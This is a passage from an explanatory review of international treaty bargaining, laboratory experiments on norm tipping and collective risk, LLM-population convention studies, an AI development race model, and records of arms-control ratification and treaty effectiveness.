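Yet a long future also makes a treaty easier to enforce, because a country that cheats has more to lose if cooperation collapses. Fearon's main finding is that the patience that helps states keep an agreement can also delay their reaching it. If governments think nobody can enforce a treaty, they have little reason to fight over its wording, and Fearon expects them either to sign something vague or not to negotiate seriously. A treaty written in six months may therefore have been quick because governments didn't expect anyone to enforce it.

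Enforcement also depends on whether states can see what others are doing. Barrett assumes that they can, while Fearon allows for a delay before they notice a violation. Harstad's survey includes a model in which cheating may go undetected. Suppose cooperation ends for good once cheating is discovered, and governments value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. They will then make the cuts that are best for the group as long as a cheater has at least an 11% chance of being caught. If they value next year's benefits at only 60% of this year's, that chance must be at least 67%. These figures are optimistic because they assume permanent punishment, which Barrett thinks states would abandon.

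World trade talks provide some support for Fearon's account of delay. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon also quotes a 1955 memo in which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

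Fearon uses these examples to illustrate his argument, not to test it. He notes that technical complexity, scientific disagreement and domestic politics also slow negotiations. The result is also less certain to hold if the parties can compromise. When bargainers can propose any division and know each other's position, standard models predict immediate agreement. When they don't know how badly the other side wants a deal, some models predict long delays and others almost none.

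If Fearon is right, negotiators could save time by making the first agreement short-term, since less would then depend on its terms. But Harstad explains that countries may put off investing in cleaner technology if they expect to renegotiate soon, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions at lower cost and the others will ask it to cut more. He also describes how members can use this problem to discourage free riding. If one country stays out, the rest sign only a short-term agreement and invest less, which hurts the absent country too. More countries may therefore join and sign a long-term agreement.

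### Consensus and the least willing party

When many countries negotiate, one that holds out too long may find that the others have made a deal without it. Fearon's example is the Single European Act, which deepened Europe's common market. When talks with Britain stalled, France and Germany repeatedly raised the possibility of forming their own free trade area. The risk of exclusion makes holding out less attractive, but only for countries that the others can do without.

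A consensus rule removes that risk by making every country indispensable. In the version of Fearon's model where neither side knows how much the other suffers without an agreement, the side that suffers less holds out longer and tends to get its way. Under consensus, that will often be the government that cares least about the problem. By Underdal's law, described earlier, this government limits what the group can agree on. Fearon's reasoning suggests that it can also control when they agree by holding out.

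Suppose five countries are willing to cut a pollutant by at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units a year, respectively, and a treaty has to require the same cut from every member.

| Members | Cut by each | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 50 |
| The keenest four | 20 | 80 |
| The keenest three | 30 | 90 |
| The keenest two | 40 | 80 |
| The keenest one | 50 | 50 |

Under consensus, the five countries can cut 50 units now, or wait while they try to persuade the least willing country to accept cuts of 20 units each, which would bring the total to 100. Over twenty years, waiting achieves more only if the persuasion takes less than ten years. Without the consensus rule, the other four countries could cut 80 units immediately and keep talking to the fifth.

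In the table, a country's limit is assumed to stay the same whoever else joins. But if the keener countries fear losing industry to an outsider, they may accept only 10 units each unless all five take part, and then leaving one out gains nothing. The table is also limited to equal cuts. If each country could promise its own maximum, all five could join and cut 150 units in total. Letting obligations differ may therefore ease the trade-off between many members and large cuts.

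### Broad agreements and demanding ones

Even among identical countries, an agreement that asks less of each member can achieve more because it can keep more members. In the model with a three-member limit, members value each other's benefits as much as their own when setting their cuts. Harstad compares this with a process in which each country sets its own pledge and gives the others' benefits a lower weight, *w*. The largest stable group then has 1 + 2/*w* members.

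| Weight on others' benefits | Largest stable group | Cut by each member | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 |

For a given number of members, a lower weight means smaller cuts. But it also makes membership less demanding, so more countries join, and each member then cuts more because more partners benefit. In this model the two effects cancel out exactly, so each member's cut stays at 2 units while the total rises.

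Modest terms lose this advantage if there are no more countries to attract. If only three countries produced the pollutant, a weight of 0.1 would mean each cut 0.2 units instead of 2. According to Harstad, a demanding treaty is also better when enough countries would join it anyway. Modest terms make most sense when a problem has many contributors and most of them are undecided.

In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) study treaties whose members take only partial account of one another's interests. They show that a small group of members can grow large over time, and find that narrow, demanding agreements tend to last longer than broad, modest ones.

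### Races between developers

In a race to build a technology, an actor that waits for an agreement may lose to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team that chooses 0.7 therefore lowers its score by 0.7 and, if it wins, has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

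Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes a win more dangerous. The model's solution is the point at which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone.

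When ability can vary between 0 and 2 points, the best team could lead the worst by up to twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. The paper's formulas then give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
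| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to make sure its own victory would be safe. Less enmity makes the race safer, because teams mind less if a careful rival wins.

Knowledge increases the risk because teams can see when cutting safety is worthwhile. A team that finds out it is weak will take more chances to catch up. If all abilities are public, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 points means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster.

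These patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than safety shortcuts, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking such shortcuts. With enmity of 0.5 and abilities between 0 and 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. When both enmity and the importance of ability are low, making all abilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

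The model assumes that the teams draw their abilities from the same range and dislike each other equally, and that the race has a single winner and a single moment of danger. Real companies release many products and can learn from each other's accidents. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, but they do not forecast the risk from any actual race.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing on safety levels. But a promise alone would be hard to keep, because a team could gain by cheating. Suppose five teams with enmity of 1, none of which knows its own ability, all promise full safety. A team that secretly lowered its safety level by 0.01 would gain 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.002 from the added danger. The teams would therefore need to check one another's precautions. An inspection might also reveal how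 close each team was to finishing, however, and in this model that knowledge usually makes teams less careful. Inspectors would ideally report on a team's precautions without disclosing its progress.

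## Laboratory experiments on norm change and collective agreement

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the payoffs, plant early adopters and run the same society again from the start, none of which anyone can do with governments. In some of the experiments described here, a group had to replace an old norm, and in others it had to raise enough money to avoid a shared loss.

### The committed quarter

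Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only what they and their partner had typed and didn't know how large the group was. Every group quickly settled on one name.

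The researchers then introduced confederates, who typed a rival name in every round whatever their partners did. In five groups the confederates made up less than a quarter of the total, and by the end only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In the other five groups the confederates made up at least a quarter. Minorities of 25 to 27% converted 72 to 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% converted all of them. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name spread to most players only in the group with the extra one.

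The model Centola and colleagues used helps explain why the change is so abrupt. Each person remembers about the last twelve partners and types whichever name was more common among them. While only the confederates use the new name, a person must have met at least seven confederates among twelve random partners to switch. The chance of this is about 1 in 260 when confederates are 20% of the group and about 1 in 70 when they are 25%. Each person who switches, even briefly, exposes others to the new name, so a small early advantage can grow. With this memory length, the tipping point in a large population is about 24%, and shorter memories lower it.

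Centola and colleagues don't expect the tipping point to be a quarter everywhere. Earlier simulations had put it as low as 10%, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30 to 40%. Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate of a third of states is close to a quarter, but it includes governments that adopted a norm for their own reasons and might change their minds, whereas the confederates in Centola's experiment never changed their position.

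Nobody in this game could profit by breaking the convention. Once most people had changed to the new name, anyone who kept the old one lost money. Agreeing on a technical standard can work the same way, but companies are often tempted to free ride on safety testing. Even if a quarter of them committed to testing, the others would still be tempted, so the finding applies to such a norm only once a penalty makes free riding unprofitable.

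### Why people keep a norm they no longer want

The confederates also had nothing to lose by moving first, unlike real early movers. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let leaders emerge among the players. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Players' preferences then switched to green one by one, at a rate everyone knew, until everyone would have earned more if the whole society had changed to green.

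When two players chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose colour was less common in the society. The first person to choose green therefore paid the most. If *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty, the tipping point is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*. The tipping point was 43% in the baseline condition, so *b* was 14% of *p*.

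Some people will switch before the tipping point because they think others will follow. In the model, someone who expects to bring the change forward by *γ* rounds switches once a share 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *γ*)*b*/*p* of the others have switched. With *b* at 14% of *p*, a person who expects to gain three rounds will switch after 22% of the others. Switching first makes sense only for someone who expects to gain more than six rounds. Given the average and spread of *γ* that Andreoni and colleagues estimated, about 1% of people would be willing to switch first. If *b* rises to 40% of *p*, which lowers the tipping point to 30%, about 55% would be willing to.

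The societies behaved much as the model predicted.

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Players choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 |
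| Prize for early movers | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 |

The model was correct for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows and fitted all of Centola's groups. This partly answers the objection that tipping points are visible only in hindsight, because the payoffs were known before play began. However, the researchers had set those payoffs themselves, and nobody has comparable figures for governments.

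When players could choose the penalty, they raised it over time, although a lower one would have helped them leave a norm that was costing them money. Andreoni and colleagues think the players wanted to avoid the expensive period in which some people choose blue and others green. Players who had just paid heavily were especially likely to raise the penalty for everyone. The wish to avoid transition costs can therefore preserve a harmful norm even when everyone would be better off without it. The trade penalties in the previous section have the same weakness. They hold a new norm in place once enough countries have adopted it, but similar penalties may already be protecting the old one.

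The poll was the most successful of the policies that did not change the payoffs. In round 14, when most players probably preferred green, they could say which colour they wanted. The vote was not binding, but players learned from it that others wanted the change too. Publishing information about preferences in other societies had a similar effect. With only six societies per condition, though, the difference between five successes and three could easily be due to chance.

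Another policy, a prize for the four players who had chosen the winning colour for longest, helped early movers but not those who might follow. It produced a group of early movers in every society, but only three societies tipped. Faster feedback reduced attempts at change, apparently because would-be leaders saw at once that most people were still choosing blue. A public list of treaty members might have the same effect while it is short. Smaller societies changed more often than the baseline ones but had the lowest earnings of any condition, because their transitions took longer. Most people who led a change, even a successful one, would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout.

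### Conventions among language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also settle on conventions without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeated the naming game with groups of 24 copies of the same model. Each copy chose a letter, gaining 100 points if it matched its partner's and losing 50 if it didn't. They gave each copy a record of its last five rounds but did not tell it that it belonged to a group. With ten letters available, groups agreed on one within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of Llama-2, the oldest model, took longer.

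The groups also favored options that their members did not favor individually. When offered only Q and M, a single copy with no history chose each about half the time, but groups of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 settled on M in all 40 trials. The imbalance came from how the models reacted to experience. A copy of Llama-3.1 that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. When it had played Q and then M, and also failed to match both times, it chose Q next in only 45%.

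This made some conventions much easier to overturn than others. The table gives the number of committed copies needed to change a group's convention.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Llama-2 groups gave up M only when two thirds of their members, a majority, were committed to Q. The Llama-3 figures are the least certain because they come from three trials in groups of a different size, and the copies had shorter memories.

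*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that group size also affects the outcome. The effect differs between models, but the results become predictable above a certain size. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) estimated tipping points for large populations of four other models, using pairs drawn from eight words for emotions. In one pair, a committed group of 3% could move a population of DeepSeek models from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63%. Another pair needed 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. In a third, the population changed spontaneously in one direction, and no committed group could reverse the change.

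All of these words earned the same reward, so the differences came from the models and the words themselves. This is another reason not to treat a quarter as a general rule. Flint and colleagues also point out that replacing the models in a population could change which of its conventions are stable. A company that updates its AI agents might therefore unintentionally weaken a useful convention among them.

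The results are weaker evidence about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulation with language models as unreliable, citing evidence that the models are inconsistent and biased. It is also unclear how well the results predict the behaviour of mixed populations, since each group contained copies of only one model.

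### Paying to avert a shared loss

Preventing a disaster usually requires lasting sacrifices, unlike changing a convention, which requires none once everyone has switched. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each player in six-person groups. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the money in the fund went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

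A player who paid €2 every round would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Groups facing the lowest risk therefore had no financial reason to reach the target, so their failure isn't evidence of poor cooperation. Groups facing a 90% risk had a strong financial reason to reach it, but only about half did.

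A threat may affect norms more if people live with it for longer. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a similar game lasting 30 days. A higher risk produced stronger norms of cooperation, and these norms eroded more slowly when the risk changed. If governments behave the same way, a norm they adopt during an alarming period might persist after the alarm has passed.

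### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten and let them discuss targets before buying poker chips. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Including their starting money, players would finish with €32.50 each if everyone bought 15 chips, and €16 if nobody bought any.

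Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Neither was binding. Some groups were uncertain about the size of the loss, some about the number of chips needed, and some about both.

| What players knew | Average proposal | Total pledged | Total bought | Disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups |
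| 150 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, players promised slightly more but delivered about half of what they promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no harmful effect.

When the threshold is known, a player who expects the others to buy 135 chips can save less than €6 by buying none, but will lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05 from the chip, for a net loss of €0.80, while the group as a whole gains €2. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, and a promise is no longer enough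 to secure cooperation.

Players' incentives explain why cooperation can survive some uncertainty about a threshold but not more. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the threshold always averaged 150 chips, but the range varied. A player who holds back a €1 chip saves €0.95, because contributing it would have returned €0.05. If the range is ten chips wide, holding back the chip raises the risk of missing the threshold by ten percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75. The model therefore predicts that cooperation will break down once the range exceeds 15.8 chips.

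| Chips needed | Players who kept their pledges | Groups certain to avoid disaster, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98% | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | 80% | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | 55% | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | 46% | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 18% | 0 |

In the 145 to 155 condition, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the 140 to 160 condition, every group failed. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 and probably come from the same sessions, so they don't count as a replication.

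Reducing scientific uncertainty may therefore do little for cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is small. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid disaster, but narrowing it to 10 helped several. Similarly, if experts agreed that AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability but could place that level only within a wide range, each developer could still hope that its next step would be harmless.

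But the dividing line also depends on how bad the disaster is. In the model, it equals the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, or €15 / €0.95. If the loss were €150, the line would move to 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would be narrow enough for cooperation to hold. Nobody tested this, and the players would have to believe in the larger loss. In the model, then, an uncertain threshold ruins cooperation only when the likely loss is small compared with the cost of prevention.

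### Students in place of governments

The groups with a known threshold succeeded only when nearly everyone was reliable. In 2012, only two of the 200 players in these groups gave much less than they had pledged, and each caused a group to fail. At that rate, about 90% of ten-player groups would have no such defector, but most groups of 100 would have at least one. Larger groups could protect themselves by aiming above the threshold, but this costs more and gives each member a better excuse to give less.

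The small stakes matter little for the theory, because multiplying every payment by a billion would leave the dividing line at 15.8 chips. They may matter more for generosity. When the threshold was uncertain, the model predicted that nobody would buy chips, but more than a third of players bought exactly ten, the number available at €0.10. Governments may be less willing to make a friendly gesture that costs billions.

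The players in Milinski's game were also alike, so an equal split was an obvious way to share the cost. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60, and shared the effort unfairly. Real negotiators have more to argue about, because they also differ in how much harm they expect and how much they have done to cause it.

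These experiments leave out domestic politics almost entirely. A student who pledges 15 chips can buy them a few minutes later without anyone's approval. Any gap between pledges and purchases was therefore the players' choice, whereas a government that fails to ratify an agreement may also have been delayed or defeated at home. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came slightly closer to real politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but this is still far from an electorate with lobbies and a press.

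Companies may fit these games even less well than states do. A player in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment gained nothing when another player fell behind. In a race to build a product, a company can benefit from a rival's caution, so the shared threat would have to outweigh both what the company could gain by winning and what it would lose by holding back.

### Rules for reaching agreement

Some experiments varied the rules of negotiation instead of the danger. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the pessimistic theory that small coalitions form when players are free to stay out, and their results supported it. But when everyone had to take part in negotiating a lowest common denominator, groups often came close to the best possible outcome. This is compatible with Underdal's law, because when all the players want roughly the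 same thing, even the least enthusiastic one is fairly enthusiastic. A consensus rule leads to worse outcomes when the players' wishes differ, as in the earlier pollution example.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested whether trade penalties could enforce contributions to a shared benefit. They were partly responding to the economist William Nordhaus, whose proposal for a "climate club" assumes that countries will agree in advance not to retaliate against its tariffs. They doubt that such a promise would hold, because fear of retaliation is what stops countries from imposing tariffs.

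Retaliation makes the early stages harder. A country that joins the club keeps free trade with the other members but starts a tariff war with every country outside. If all countries are the same size, joining can't benefit a country until more than half of the others have joined, however damaging the tariffs are. For example, suppose there are 100 countries, contributing costs each country a net 3 units, and a tariff war costs each side 0.5 units. The model implies that a country will join only after 53 others have. The tipping point of 25 countries in the previous section was possible only because nobody retaliated.

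*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) describes an experiment in which groups voted on whether to link trade to contributions. Under one rule, a single vote in favour made everyone play the linked game. Under the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes in favour passed the tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that players decided independently and without commitment under the first rule, while the agreement under the second rule committed them.

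Groups tried linkage more often when one vote was enough than when a majority was required, but they were less likely to coordinate afterward. On balance, players earned more under the majority rule, especially when trade was worth little compared with the shared benefit. This supports the earlier suggestion of setting a treaty's minimum membership just above the tipping point.

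## What records of many treaties show about speed

Outside the laboratory, researchers can only compare treaties whose rules and dates are on record. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns on intellectual property, listed about 50 treaties with the number of ratifications each needed to enter into force. The table below takes eight from that list and adds the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

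| Treaty | Year of adoption | Ratifications required | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1989 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control | 2003 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Framework Convention on Climate Change | 1992 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants | 2001 | 50 | 3.0 |
| WIPO Copyright Treaty | 1996 | 30 | 5.2 |
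| Underwater Cultural Heritage Convention | 2001 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 1966 | 35 | 9.0 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 |

The number of ratifications required explains little of this spread. The climate convention needed 50 and took less than two years, while a 1973 agreement on classifying the pictures in trademarks needed five and took twelve. In KEI's list, the median intellectual property treaty needed five ratifications and took about three and a half years, while the median treaty on other subjects needed 20 and took just under two.

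Requiring more ratifications probably doesn't make governments ratify faster. Negotiators may set a high number because they already expect many governments to join, in which case the treaty's popularity explains both the high number and the speed. A low number doesn't guarantee speed either. The Hague convention on choice of court agreements needed only two ratifications but was still not in force when KEI compiled its list, at least seven years after adoption.

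These dates also leave out most of the work. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, examined ten arms control treaties, and found that most such treaties take years or decades to prepare. Officials work out definitions and inspection methods, then wait for a political opening. A treaty that goes from adoption to entry into force in two years may therefore have moved quickly because people started work long before anyone called a conference.

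### A treaty that 44 named states must ratify

The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the test ban, set up a body to discuss it in 1982 but began substantive negotiations only in 1994. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the states that must join under the treaty's minimum-participation clause are the 44 members of the conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies it.

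*History of the Treaty*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that India objected to this rule as unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. India also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. When India refused to join a consensus in Geneva, Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. India could not block the text there, but it can still block entry into force because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty.

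Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified the treaty. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the others: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia has revoked its ratification. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify. Russia's withdrawal moved the treaty one ratification further from taking effect.

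Other states kept joining. By August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*. Only about 5% of signatories had not ratified, but they included the United States, China and Russia. A rule requiring any 44 ratifications would have brought the treaty into force long ago, without binding those three.

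Requiring ratification by particular states does not always cause delay. The Outer Space Treaty needed only five ratifications, but three of them had to come from the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. All three were willing, and the treaty took effect in under ten months. Such a rule is risky because it gives each named state a veto for as long as the treaty remains open, including under future governments that the negotiators could not foresee.

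Entry into force is also a poor guide to what states do. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Testing nearly ended under a treaty that is not in force, although the nuclear powers may have had other reasons to stop, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to start again. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether took effect after three and a half years, but Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts no nuclear-armed state among the treaty's 74 parties at the end of 2025.

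### Signatures without ratification

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden invited about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students to a two-day research sprint using its database of 128 arms control agreements. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the ratification gap. The sprint was long enough to find patterns but too short to rule out many explanations for them.

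The largest gaps listed, measured as the share of signatories that had not ratified, were 100% for the Iran nuclear deal, 28% for the nuclear weapons ban, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales. The Iran figure is 100% only because the deal's makers designed it as a political agreement that would not need the US Senate's approval. A treaty can rank as fast even when many signatories have not ratified it. The Outer Space Treaty is among the fastest in the table above, yet more than a quarter of its signatories have not ratified it, according to the database.

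These percentages depend on careful counting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the number of states that have signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty falls from 33 to 25 in newer UN records. For the nuclear weapons ban, they give a newer figure of 21 out of 95 signatories, whereas Norwegian People's Aid counted 25 at the end of 2025. The lower figure probably comes from subtracting all 74 parties from the 95 signatories, even though four of those parties joined without signing first.

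Andersson Sundén and colleagues expected badly designed treaties to have larger gaps. They tested whether the gap was related to the number of verification mechanisms, to procedures for compliance and disputes, or to whether an agreement had two parties or many. None of these relationships was statistically significant. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, perhaps because credible checks reassure governments, but the correlation was weak.

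One limitation is the measure of strictness. In *Trust but Quantify*, another team at the sprint, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), pointed out that verification also depends on how much inspectors may see, who employs them and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. A treaty with one powerful inspectorate could be stricter than one with four weak reporting rules.

The ratification gap also leaves out states that never sign. Suppose a treaty without inspections attracts 100 signatures and 75 ratifications, while a version with inspections would attract 40 signatures and 38 ratifications. The version with inspections has a gap of 5% instead of 25%, but about half as many members. So the result doesn't establish that governments are indifferent to inspections, because those most opposed to them may not have signed.

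Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the main cause of the gap, though they base this on earlier research and individual cases, not on the database. US ratification requires two thirds of the Senate. They suggest that delay in China has more to do with strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. The longer ratification takes, the more likely a change of government becomes. In 2019, six years after the Arms Trade Treaty was adopted, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature. The researchers also warn against applying the finding on inspections directly to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

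### When governments accept inspection

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used the same database at the same sprint to rank agreements by type of oversight. The top category contains agreements that let an independent body check what states do. The next contains agreements that rely on states' own reports, followed by those that only let members raise concerns. The largest category, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

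Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In these totals, a minor regional pact counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. A decade without new agreements might also mean that earlier ones already covered the weapons that were easiest to control. But the drop from 17 to none is too large to be explained by administrative delays.

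Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when rivals feel highly vulnerable to each other. Bennett, by contrast, found trust helpful but not essential, since states join arms control treaties out of self-interest. Timing matters in both accounts. If opportunities for agreement are brief, governments may miss them unless they have already settled the technical details. This would also explain why a treaty that took decades to prepare can look fast in a table of dates.

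### Which treaties changed anything

Bringing a treaty into force soon after its adoption achieves little if the treaty then has no effect. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, answered "Not really" when the magazine Nautilus asked him whether international treaties work.

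Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The review found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, the fastest treaty in the table above, did worst of all. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman associate the convention with worse human rights practices and more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that violations have few consequences. If so, the convention's speed and its poor results may both be because governments risk little by joining.

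Outside trade and finance, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with greater effectiveness. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports Barrett's emphasis on giving states a reason to stay in a treaty and comply. Inspection may achieve little without penalties, but it can still help, since members can't punish cheating they haven't noticed.

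Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have smaller effects. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiators weaken a text to accommodate more governments, as Underdal's law predicts. They call this relationship suggestive. It may partly reflect subject matter, because the effective treaties came from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and trade was the field where treaties worked anyway.

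Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signature, and studies of entry into force found none. Hoffman and colleagues infer that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, and that much of this change happens during negotiation and signing. If so, the years a treaty spends waiting for ratifications matter less than they seem to, which fits the history of the test ban. But governments may also sign after they have begun to change course for other reasons, and a study that measures effects from signature would attribute that change to the treaty.

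The review's bleak title needs some qualification. Researchers have studied some treaties too little to detect a benefit. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child health, the team also converted each result into a z-statistic, which expresses how far a result stands out from chance variation. A small effect measured precisely could therefore score higher than a large one measured poorly.

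### Easy problems and missing treaties

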